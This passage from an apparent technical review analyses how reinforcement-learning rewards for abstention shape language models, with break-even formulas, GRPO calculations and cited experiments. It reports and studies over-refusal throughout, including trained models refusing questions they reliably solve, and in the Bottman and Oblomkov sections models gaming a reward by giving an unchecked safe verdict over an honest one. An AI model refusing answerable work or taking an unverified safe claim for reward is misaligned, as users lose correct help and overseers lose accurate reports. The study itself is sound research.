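The drop in accuracy is clearer when 50% of the training problems are unanswerable. Average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shi, Zhao and Song report accuracy on answerable problems but not how often the models refused them, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from over-refusal. A 50% mix also removes half of the solvable problems from training.

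### The mixing ratio as a hidden break-even rate

There is a reason to expect over-refusal as the mix grows. Suppose a share *u* of the training questions is unanswerable, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Let *p* be its success rate on the answerable ones. Refusing earns 1 on the unanswerable questions and 0 on the others, so it earns *u* on average. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*. Refusing therefore pays more when

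$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, the success rate at which answering and refusing earn the same reward. The developer sets it indirectly by choosing the mix. This result is derived here from the reward; Shi, Zhao and Song do not report it.

| Unanswerable share | Hidden break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

If 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones they are should still attempt any question that, if answerable, it has more than about an 11% chance of getting right. If 30% are unanswerable, that threshold rises to about 43%. At 50%, refusing every question earns at least as much reward as answering, however good the model is.

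Most models can tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Suppose a question has features that are *L* times as common among the unanswerable training questions as among the answerable ones. The condition for refusing then becomes

$$p < L\,\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Suppose the model would get a question right 60% of the time if it is answerable. When 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only if *L* is above 5.4, so the question must look strongly unanswerable. When 50% are unanswerable, the threshold falls to 0.6, and the model should then refuse some questions that look more like the answerable ones.

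Peng and colleagues published the same inequality in terms of the probability a model assigns to a problem being unsolvable. A model that solves 10% of solvable problems should declare a problem unsolvable once that probability exceeds 9%. They worried that a weak model would learn to call every problem unsolvable, so they subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever a model called a solvable problem unsolvable.

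A penalty of size *c* lowers the hidden break-even rate to *u*/(1 − *u*) − *c*. In Peng and colleagues' data, 289 of the 637 training problems were unsolvable, so the break-even rate is 0.83 without the penalty and 0.33 with it. The penalty had a small effect on Qwen3-4B in the expected direction. Accuracy on solvable problems rose from 60.6% to 62.6%, and detection of unsolvable ones fell from 84.8% to 81.5%.

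If the training data contains no unsolvable problems, the same penalty makes the break-even rate negative, so calling a problem unsolvable is never the better choice. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, it detected only 4.2% of unsolvable problems, compared with 68.8% when they also left out the penalty. A penalty for false refusals is therefore useful only alongside questions that the model should refuse. But leaving it out can lead to excessive refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model without one on a mix of about 30% SUM questions, and it refused 36.2% of answerable questions.

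The experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues is a harder test of whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which puts the hidden break-even rate at 1.5. A success rate can't exceed 1, so a model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds should have refused every question. With a reward for accuracy alone, the models abstained more on unanswerable questions, and their accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 0.02 on average, so they must have learned to distinguish the two kinds quite well. But the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so some of the cues the models used may have been specific to those collections.

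### When the model never tries refusing

A reward for refusing has no effect until the model refuses. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, report a search agent that refused only 0.2% of questions after ordinary training, a rate that mixing in unanswerable questions hardly changed. If a model refuses 0.2% of the time and GRPO samples 16 responses to each question, the chance that a group contains at least one refusal is

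$$1 - 0.998^{16} \approx 0.03.$$

In the other 97% of groups on unanswerable questions, every response earns 0 and the model learns nothing.

When the model does refuse an unanswerable question, GRPO reinforces the refusal strongly. A group with one refusal and 15 wrong answers has a mean reward of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the refusal gets an advantage of about +3.9. But the model sometimes refuses answerable questions too. In a group with nine correct answers, six wrong ones and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about −1.1.

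If 10% of the training questions are unanswerable, there are nine answerable questions for each unanswerable one. If the model occasionally refuses both kinds at the same rate, the total push on refusals is about −10 from the nine answerable questions and +3.9 from the unanswerable one, so training would make refusals rarer. To prevent this, the developer needs either a model whose first few refusals are mostly on unanswerable questions or a larger share of unanswerable questions in the mix.

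With a 30% mix, the same calculation gives roughly −8 against +12, so refusals would become more common, even though answering earns more on average at a success rate of 60%, above the break-even rate of 43%. GRPO doesn't follow the average reward exactly because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a lone success in a group of failures. The break-even calculation fits Shi, Zhao and Song's PPO setup better, because that setup has no groups to normalise.

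PPO has the same difficulty with rare refusals. If 10% of the questions are unanswerable, they account for about 102 of the 1,024 responses in a batch. A model that refuses 0.2% of the time would receive a reward for refusing about once every five steps, or roughly 40 times during training.

This is probably why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to learn from the 10% mix. With 30%, its average refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose to about 0.9 while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed near 0.49, so it could tell the two apart. The 10% mix rewarded the same behaviour much less often. The instruction-tuned models usually reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, while the untuned Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150. A model that has learned to follow instructions is more likely to try "I don't know" when the prompt suggests it, so it starts earning the reward sooner.

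### Acting on a gap it has already noticed

A model could improve at refusing because it gets better at noticing missing information, or because it starts to act on what it already notices. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They trained two reasoning models with GRPO on a mix of complete problems and problems with a missing premise. A judge model then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing premise.

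Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noted in its reasoning that information was missing in 45.3% of the incomplete problems, but it abstained on only 18.6%. After training, it noted the gap in 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%. It therefore detected gaps about 1.4 times as often, while the share of detected gaps that led it to abstain doubled, from 41% to 81%. Most of the improvement came from acting on gaps that the model already detected. This fits the earlier finding in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that models identify the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but continue after that.

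After training, the DeepSeek model still answered 99.4% of complete problems, and its share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 91.8% to 90.3%. Gu and colleagues subtracted 1 for refusing a complete problem. With that penalty, refusing every question can't get a higher reward than answering unless over half of the training questions are unanswerable. The model also did no worse on harder mathematics, as the share of olympiad-level problems it solved at least once in eight attempts went from 76.7% to 77.8%.

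However, Gu and colleagues got almost the same abstention rates without any training. When they told the original model to check first whether the problem contained all the necessary information, it abstained on 52.7% of the incomplete problems, the same rate as the trained model. For the other model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the rate was 65.8% with the prompt and 63.6% with training. The prompt reduced accuracy on complete problems slightly more than training did. So this kind of training seems to make a model do by default what it could already do when asked.

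### Did the models learn the limits of their knowledge?

Shi, Zhao and Song go further and argue that their models learned to reason about their own uncertainty and recognise the limits of what they know. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on SelfAware rose from 9% to 99%, although all its unanswerable training questions were about mathematics.

They tested only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions and reported no accuracy on answerable factual questions. As with R-Tuning, the score therefore can't rule out blanket refusal, in this case of everything outside mathematics. The model could have learned such a rule in training, because every question it was rewarded for answering was a math problem with a definite result, unlike a question about the location of aliens. The model also refused more often on SelfAware than on SUM's own test set, where it refused 90%. Blanket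 refusal would produce that pattern, but SelfAware could also be easier, since many of its questions plainly have no answer. Testing the model on ordinary factual questions would show whether it refuses those too.

The evidence is much better within mathematics, where the model learned to recognise when a problem lacks something it needs. The same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP and correctly answered 85% of the problems in GSM8K, so it refused at most 15% of those. Both sets consist of short word problems, and people wrote the UMWP questions, so the model is unlikely to have relied only on traces of o3-mini's rewriting.

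Recognizing that a question has no answer is a different skill from recognizing that a problem is beyond the model's ability. On solvable problems, the label-dependent reward is the ordinary binary reward, under which refusing never earns more than attempting an answer. A model that could identify unanswerable questions perfectly would therefore earn the most by never refusing a solvable one. As a model gets better at telling the two apart, it has less incentive to refuse solvable problems that are too hard for it.

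The model may still refuse some hard but solvable problems, because it can't always tell whether a problem it fails to solve is impossible or just difficult. When it can't tell, refusing earns more reward on average if its success rate is below the hidden break-even rate. These refusals should become rarer as the model gets better at detecting defects in problems.

Peng and colleagues treat the two reasons for refusing as separate skills. Their models can reply that a problem is unsolvable or that it is beyond their capabilities, and each reply has its own reward. After 320 training steps, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. But learning to identify unsolvable problems did not teach it to say when a solvable one was too hard. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got about 30% of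 the solvable ones wrong and never replied that one was beyond its capabilities.

A model can also learn to detect some kinds of unsolvable problem but not others. After 120 training steps with unsolvable data, Peng and colleagues' Llama model identified 98% of the graphs with no Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point exactly once. But it identified only 4% of the impossible Game24 puzzles, down from 48% before training, even though the training data contained equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable examples of both tasks. Training raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 69% to 87% on a new kind of logic puzzle, but only from 0% to 15.8% on impossible versions of the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game.

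### Refusing only when the prompt mentions it

Shi, Zhao and Song put their "I don't know" instruction in every prompt, and Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise told their models that information might be missing. Real users seldom add such a sentence. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data that included SUM questions, with the refusal instruction in half of the prompts. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

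The result is surprising because half of the training took place without the instruction. The shortage of refusals described above may explain it. With the instruction in the prompt, the model answers "I don't know" often enough for training to reinforce it. Without the instruction, the model may never refuse and so never receive the reward. Training would then strengthen refusals only for prompts that contain the instruction. Wang and colleagues gave a small fixed reward for refusals instead of the label-dependent reward, so their result doesn't show directly how Shi, Zhao and Song's models would behave. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a deployed model receives before the user's message.

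Supervised training on refusals can weaken this dependence. As a baseline, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 80,000 worked solutions. Of these, 29% were for SUM problems and ended in an abstention. None of the training prompts suggested that the model could abstain. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter version still abstained 26.1% of the time under a normal prompt, so it no longer needed a prompt that allowed abstention. However, it got fewer answerable questions right than a model trained with the paper's proposed method.

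## What does a fixed refusal reward ask a model to do?

Unlike training on unanswerable questions, a fixed refusal reward gives a model credit for declining a solvable problem that is too hard for it. The developer chooses one number for a correct answer, one for an abstention and one for a wrong answer, and applies the same three numbers to every question.

### The break-even rate

Call the three rewards *c* (correct), *a* (abstain) and *w* (wrong). If the model gets a question right with probability *p*, answering earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and abstaining always earns *a*. Answering therefore earns more when

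$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, which lies between 0 and 1 only if abstaining earns more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. Under a binary reward, where abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the rate is 0. If abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, the rate is 1 and answering never earns more than abstaining.

The formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all three doesn't change the break-even rate. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because the number cancels. For example, if a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, adding 1 to each reward and then halving it gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the break-even rate is still 0.5. When rewards are scaled so that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the break-even rate equals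 the refusal reward.

GRPO also treats the two versions identically. In the earlier group of four responses, with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", either set of rewards gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.51, each wrong answer −0.90 and the abstention +0.30. Under a binary reward, the abstention's advantage was −0.58. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, rescaling the rewards changes the size of each training step but not its direction.

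### Converting between scales

Researchers use different scales, which makes their refusal rewards hard to compare. Wei and colleagues use 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps 1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers but uses a range of refusal rewards from −0.95 to 0.3. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) sets the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar penalty for grading tests, and calculate it from the confidence *t* they want a model to have before it answers. *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) uses much more lopsided rewards for a system that searches a database of facts.

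| Source | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal reward only | 1 | *a* | 0 | *a* |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 | *a* | −1 | (1 + *a*)/2, here 0.025 to 0.65 |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | *t* |
| Godin and colleagues | 10 | 0 | −0.1 | about 0.01 |

The penalty grows quickly as the break-even rate rises, from 1 at a rate of 0.5 to 9 at a rate of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a rate of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the rate at 0.67.

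A negative refusal reward can still favour abstaining. On Jha and colleagues' scale, a refusal reward of −0.25 gives a break-even rate of 0.375, so the model should abstain on a question it gets right a third of the time. At −0.5 the rate is 0.25, which is what random guessing achieves on their four-option medical questions. Since a model can always guess, abstaining at that setting never has a higher expected reward than answering. Neither of the models they trained by reinforcement learning alone abstained on any of those questions.

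### Chow's rule

The break-even calculation is much older than language models. Chow (1957) looked for the best character-reading system after giving separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declined to name the character. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and considers the case in which a correct reading carries no penalty, a rejection carries some penalty and an error carries a larger one. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

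Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule in the form researchers still use. The system finds the most probable class for an observation and rejects the observation if that class's probability is below a threshold. The relative penalties for error and rejection determine the threshold.

Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, address a different problem: when physicists should discard a measurement. They set the penalty for a correct decision at 0, an error at 1 and a rejection at λ. Reporting the most probable hypothesis, which has probability *p*, then has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the best policy is to report it when *p* is at least 1 − λ. The break-even formula gives the same threshold with these penalties as negative rewards. Combes and Ferrie also note that if rejection has no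 penalty, rejecting everything is as good as any other policy.

The rule sets a minimum expected precision. If a model answers only questions with a success rate above 0.6, then on average more than 60% of its answers will be correct. Raising the break-even rate removes some correct answers, even for a model that follows the rule perfectly. A rate slightly above 0.6 makes it abstain on questions that it solves about six times in ten, so every ten extra abstentions remove about six correct answers and four wrong ones.

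### One reward, different decisions

A fixed reward can suit questions of different difficulty, although critics often say it can't. Abstaining earns the same on every question, but answering earns more on average on an easy question than on a hard one, so the best policy answers the easy question and may decline the hard one. *TIAR* (2026) derives the 0.5 cut-off from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and then criticises this scheme for treating all questions as equally difficult, which isn't true of the objective.

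The training signal also differs between questions. In a GRPO group, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below the break-even rate. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, this means the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that abstaining is penalised in any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer, but the group of four above is a counterexample.

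*TIAR* replaces the fixed refusal reward with 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the success rate. Answering still earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so abstaining still earns more when *p* is below 0.5, but the difference between the two choices doubles. Any benefit must therefore come from changing how the model learns.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the developer is choosing between refusal rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. For each refusal reward, the table shows whether answering or refusing is the model's better choice on three questions, with the average reward for that choice in brackets.

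| Success rate | Refusal reward of 0.2 | Refusal reward of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Answer (0.9) | Answer (0.9) |
| 0.4 | Answer (0.4) | Abstain (0.6) |
| 0.05 | Abstain (0.2) | Abstain (0.6) |

With 100 questions of each kind, a model that answers everything gets 135 right and 165 wrong on average. Under the lower refusal reward, the best policy gets 130 right and 70 wrong. Under the higher one, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The two policies differ on the middle group of questions, where abstaining gives up 40 correct answers to avoid 60 wrong ones.

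Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With a refusal reward of 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.4 more than abstaining and a wrong one earns 0.6 less, so the harm of a wrong answer is 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one. Avoiding 60 wrong answers is then worth more than giving 40 correct ones. With a refusal reward of 0.2, that ratio falls to a quarter, and the model should attempt the questions.

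### Intended and unintended losses

If the developer considers wrong answers that harmful, the 40 lost correct answers are an intended loss. The model has done what the reward specified, and a developer who dislikes the result should lower the refusal reward. Abstaining on the questions with a success rate of 0.9 would be an unintended loss and a fault in training, because answering them would bring more reward under either refusal reward.

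A plain count of over-refusals combines intended and unintended losses of correct answers. Suppose the refusal reward is 0.6 and a trained model abstains on ten questions that it would get right 40% of the time and ten that it would get right 90% of the time. It loses about 13 correct answers, of which about four are intended losses from the first group and nine are unintended losses from the second. To tell them apart, a developer has to make the model answer each declined question several times and compare its success rate on that question with the break-even rate.

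Both kinds of loss seem to occur in earlier experiments by Godin and colleagues, which Jha and colleagues cite as the source of their three-valued reward. Godin and colleagues trained an agent, a small neural network rather than a language model, to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. If the link from France to its capital is missing, for example, the agent might go from France to its president and then to the city where he lives. At each step it could also choose "no answer". They report that an agent rewarded equally for a correct answer and for "no answer" learned to always choose "no answer", as expected when the break-even rate is 1.

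They therefore made "no answer" neutral and, after trying various values, set the reward at 10 for correct answers and −0.1 for errors. On the public dataset FB15k-237, the resulting agent declined 41.5% of the questions. Its precision was 40.1%, compared with 24.8% for an agent trained on a binary reward, and it answered only slightly fewer of all the questions correctly (23.5% versus 24.8%).

With a break-even rate of about 1%, the agent should have declined only questions it had almost no chance of answering correctly. Most of the questions it declined were probably like that, since 41.5 extra abstentions per 100 questions lost only 1.3 correct answers. But that is about 3% of the extra abstentions, which is above the break-even rate, and under these rewards the agent earned slightly less per question than the one that always answered would have (2.31 against 2.40). Godin and colleagues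 had picked the agent with the best balance between precision and the share of questions answered, and by that measure it was clearly better. They hadn't chosen the rewards to reflect how harmful an error would be.

When the reward for a correct answer was cut to 0.625, the agent answered almost nothing. The break-even rate was then about 14%, well below the 24.8% of questions that the ordinary agent got right. Answering every question as well as that agent would have earned about 0.08 per question, compared with 0 for declining everything. Early in training, the agent's success rate may have been below 14%. Declining would then have earned more reward than answering, and the agent could have stopped attempting questions before it improved.

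### What the rule assumes

To follow the rule, a model needs some sense of how likely it is to be right, but not an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A model that can't distinguish the three kinds of question in the worked example can only use its average success rate, 0.45, to decide whether to answer. It should therefore answer every question if refusing earns 0.2, including those it nearly always gets wrong, and abstain on every question if refusing earns 0.6, including those it nearly always gets right. At a refusal reward of 0.6, the model gains little by learning to tell the questions apart, because the best policy would raise its average reward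 only from 0.6 to 0.7 per question.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. If a system overestimates its chances of being right on one class and underestimates them on another, it accepts too many cases of the first and rejects too many of the second. Raising a single threshold corrects the first error but makes the second worse, so the paper recommends a separate threshold for each class.

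They tested this on optical and radar images of English farmland, where two classifiers had to label each pixel as one of five kinds of land, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds using the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. The theoretical point still holds, and it is a better reason than difficulty to vary a refusal reward. A language model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about mathematics might need a different reward in each subject.

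The rule also assumes that the success rate doesn't change. Chow's machine simply compared a probability with a threshold for each character, but a language model is still learning while it is trained with the refusal reward. Suppose practice would raise its success rate on a question from 0.4 to 0.8. A refusal reward of 0.6 favours abstaining at 0.4 and answering at 0.8, but a model that abstains doesn't get the practice it needs to improve.

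Bottman and Oblomkov observed a success rate crossing the break-even rate in this way on a logic task, where the safe option was a claim that nobody checked instead of "I don't know". In one set of runs, an attempt had to succeed about 81% of the time to earn as much as the safe option. The model's attempts succeeded 77% of the time before training and 86% to 87% after it. A developer who applied the rule to the 77% rate would have concluded that the model should stop trying. Bottman and Oblomkov also note that GRPO can shift the effective threshold because it divides by the standard deviation.

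Finally, setting the reward requires knowing how harmful errors are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that this is usually unknown in practice, and sets limits on the rejection rate instead. Wei and colleagues say that the value of an abstention should depend on where the model will be used, but their default value is zero. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning, describes its fixed refusal reward both as the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to someone else, and as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. These two uses can conflict, because a developer who adjusts the reward until the abstention rate looks right may end up with a break-even rate that has little to do with the harm of a wrong answer.

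Even a well-chosen constant represents only one view of that harm. A wrong birthday in a pub quiz and a wrong dose of medicine get the same penalty. The developer sets the break-even rate during training, and users can't change it when they want more or less caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this criticism of fixed rewards and trains models to follow a confidence target that the user states. Kalai and colleagues also want tests to state the target in the prompt, so that one model could suit every threshold.

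## Why does a fixed refusal reward suppress answers the model could have got right?

Trained models often refuse questions when answering would have earned a higher reward. The reward determines which behaviour is best, but training has to reach that behaviour through many small updates, and several features of those updates push the model towards refusing.

### Training uses the current success rate

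GRPO compares samples from the model as it is now. Bottman and Oblomkov work out what this means for a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, using the version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal *a*. In a group of *n* samples, *k* refuse and the rest attempt an answer, with success rate *p*. The mean reward is (*ka* + (*n* − *k*)*p*)/*n* on average, so the expected advantages are

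$$A_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(a-p), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(p-a).$$

Suppose two of eight samples refuse, the success rate *p* is 0.4 and the refusal reward *a* is 0.6. Each refusal then has an expected advantage of +0.15 and each attempt −0.05. As under the break-even rule, whether training favors refusing or attempting depends on whether *p* is below or above *a*. The formula doesn't include the success rate the model would reach with more practice.

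Correct answers still have a positive advantage in such a group, because they earn more than the mean. Training therefore makes attempts rarer but more accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. If the success rate passes the break-even rate while attempts are still common, training starts to favour answering again. If the model stops attempting answers first, it keeps refusing.

They tested this on abstention with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K. Refusing earned 0, and they varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers to the training problems were correct, so the predicted critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties and tested it on 500 held-out problems.

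| Penalty, relative to 2.34 | Break-even rate | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.37 | 2 | Abstained on 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 0.65 | 1 | Abstained on 3% |
| 1.25 times | 0.75 | 1 | Answered 94% |
| Four times | 0.90 | 2 | Abstained on at least 99% |

The untrained model abstained on 2% of problems. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, refusing earned more than answering at first, but the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 0.75 within 40 steps, so it kept answering. Accuracy also rose in the runs at a quarter of the critical penalty, from 0.71 to 0.79 in one seed and from 0.73 to 0.79 in the other, although those runs hardly abstained at all. The rise at the higher penalty is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the model refusing hard problems.

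At four times the critical penalty, accuracy on attempted problems reached only 0.80 and 0.77, and the model stopped attempting problems between steps 40 and 80. By then it refused even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Refusing all of those can't maximise the expected reward, although a few may have had a true success rate below 0.90, since a problem the model solves 80% of the time has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row.

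Practice alone might not have been enough in these two runs, because even the models that kept answering reached only about 0.79 in the first 60 steps. The clearest evidence for the race comes from the logic task, where the model had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. Saying that the goal followed earned a guaranteed reward of 0.6 without a valid proof, even when the claim was false. Saying that it didn't follow earned more, but only if the model also gave a complete list of everything that did follow, which a program checked.

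As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checking program with a lottery that rewarded the same attempts at random, as often as the starting model's attempts had been valid. Both rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In the earlier setting, where attempts began at 77% and had to reach 81%, honesty (the share of false goals that the model reported as false) first fell substantially in all four runs with the checker, reaching 6% in one. It then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less.

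A model can improve fast enough to avoid collapse only if it starts close to the threshold. When attempts had to succeed about 97% of the time, both seeds collapsed even with the checker. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery for abstention, so the only evidence that improvement rescued the model in the "I don't know" case is a single run at 1.25 times the critical penalty.

### Refusals on hard questions spread to easy ones

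The race explains why a model might give up on a question it doesn't yet get right often enough, but not why the GSM8K model refused problems it had always solved. Training on some problems must have changed how the model responded to others.

The right answer differs from one question to the next, but "I don't know" is the same short output everywhere. All questions also share the model's weights. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse one question changes those weights, and can make it more likely to refuse the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this with a first-order approximation. If *x*ⱼ is the log-odds of refusing question *j*, one training step changes it by about

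$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j\rangle,$$

where η is the step size and *P*ᵢ is the push towards refusing from the group of samples on question *i*. The last factor is the coupling, which measures how much a weight change that affects refusal on question *i* also affects it on question *j*. With no coupling between questions, each would settle according to its own success rate. If every pair were equally coupled, refusal would rise or fall on all questions together, according to the sum of the pushes.

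The expected push from one group is

$$\mathbb{E}P_i = (n-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\,(a-p_i),$$

where *h*ᵢ is the probability of refusing. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. The refusal reward is 0.5, so the gap between refusing and answering is 0.4 on both kinds, in opposite directions. If the model refuses 5% of the time on hard questions and 0.5% on easy ones, the push towards refusing from the hard questions is nearly ten times the push against it from the easy ones.

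In this example, a model that already tends to refuse the right questions gets a stronger shared push towards refusal, because groups on easy questions rarely contain a refusal that training could discourage. As refusals spread to the easy questions, those groups start to discourage refusal. Whether the model then learns to separate the two kinds of question depends on how strongly they are coupled and how many answers remain by then. This calculation applies the formula to abstention, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure the coupling there.

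They measured how much an update on one kind of program or goal moved the model's verdict on the other kind. They used the logic task and a code task in which a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. On the code task, the verdict "correct" always earned 0.3. "Buggy" earned more if the function was buggy and the model gave an input on which it failed. On both tasks, an update on one kind moved the verdict on the other kind 0.89 to 1.03 times as much as it moved the verdict on its own kind.

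That coupling was strong enough to suppress attempts that the reward favoured. In one run, reporting a bug in a buggy program earned 25% more on average than giving the safe verdict. But half of the training programs were correct, and training on those reinforced the answer "correct" for buggy programs too. The share of bugs that the model reported fell from 66% to zero by step 30 and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. In another run, which used only buggy programs, the model reported 92% of bugs by step 10. By step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, although it had not trained on any correct programs in that run. Each run used a single seed.

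Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with refusals in *Abstention as an Action*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, rewarding correct answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving zero for refusals. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything lost points on average. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer 500 held-out questions it knew well.

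The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three seeds. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. It had kept its knowledge, so these refusals were over-refusal.

In control runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds, which is good evidence that training on the hard questions caused the model to refuse the easy ones. They also prove that a model with an independent setting for each question wouldn't collapse like this and would end up close to Chow's rule.

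However, the experiment was designed to produce this effect. The mix had to lose points on average, and the model had to begin with one of two fixed words, one for answering and one for refusing. A model that can reason first and refuse in its own words might better separate easy questions from hard ones. The GSM8K runs show some of this separation. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training, and on 1% of those it had solved more often.

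### A group of refusals teaches nothing

If all 16 samples in a group refuse, every advantage is zero, whatever the refusal reward is. The group then pushes the model neither further towards refusing nor back towards answering, even on a question it would always get right if it answered.

Training can make the model answer a question again only if at least one response in a group attempts it. If the model attempts the question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain an attempt. If it attempts the question 0.1% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups do. The expected update also shrinks, because its factor *h*(1 − *h*) approaches zero as the refusal probability *h* approaches one.

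*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a model produces one outcome almost every time, the expected policy gradient (the average direction and size of the update) is at most a constant times the combined probability of all other outcomes. This applies equally to a model that always succeeds, always fails or always refuses, so it explains why a model stays stuck on refusing but not why it started refusing every time.

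Many training set-ups include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Che and colleagues show that it does very little to pull the model back. If *q* is the probability of answering, the pull on its log-odds is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*) times the distance moved. For a model that started out answering 88% of the time, that distance grows from about 9 when *q* is one in a thousand to 13.5 when *q* is one in a hundred thousand, but *q*(1 − *q*) falls a hundredfold, so the pull almost disappears.

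The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. For the same starting model, it is about 2.1 before weighting. With the weight of 0.001 that Bottman and Oblomkov used, it would be about 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, Che and colleagues measured a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step, the reward gradient in the control run was 108.

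Some developers discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected push per sampled answer unchanged. The optimiser avoids processing the discarded groups, but the remaining groups have the same balance between answering and refusing as before. A bonus for varied behaviour also did not help in Arora and colleagues' experiments on maze navigation.

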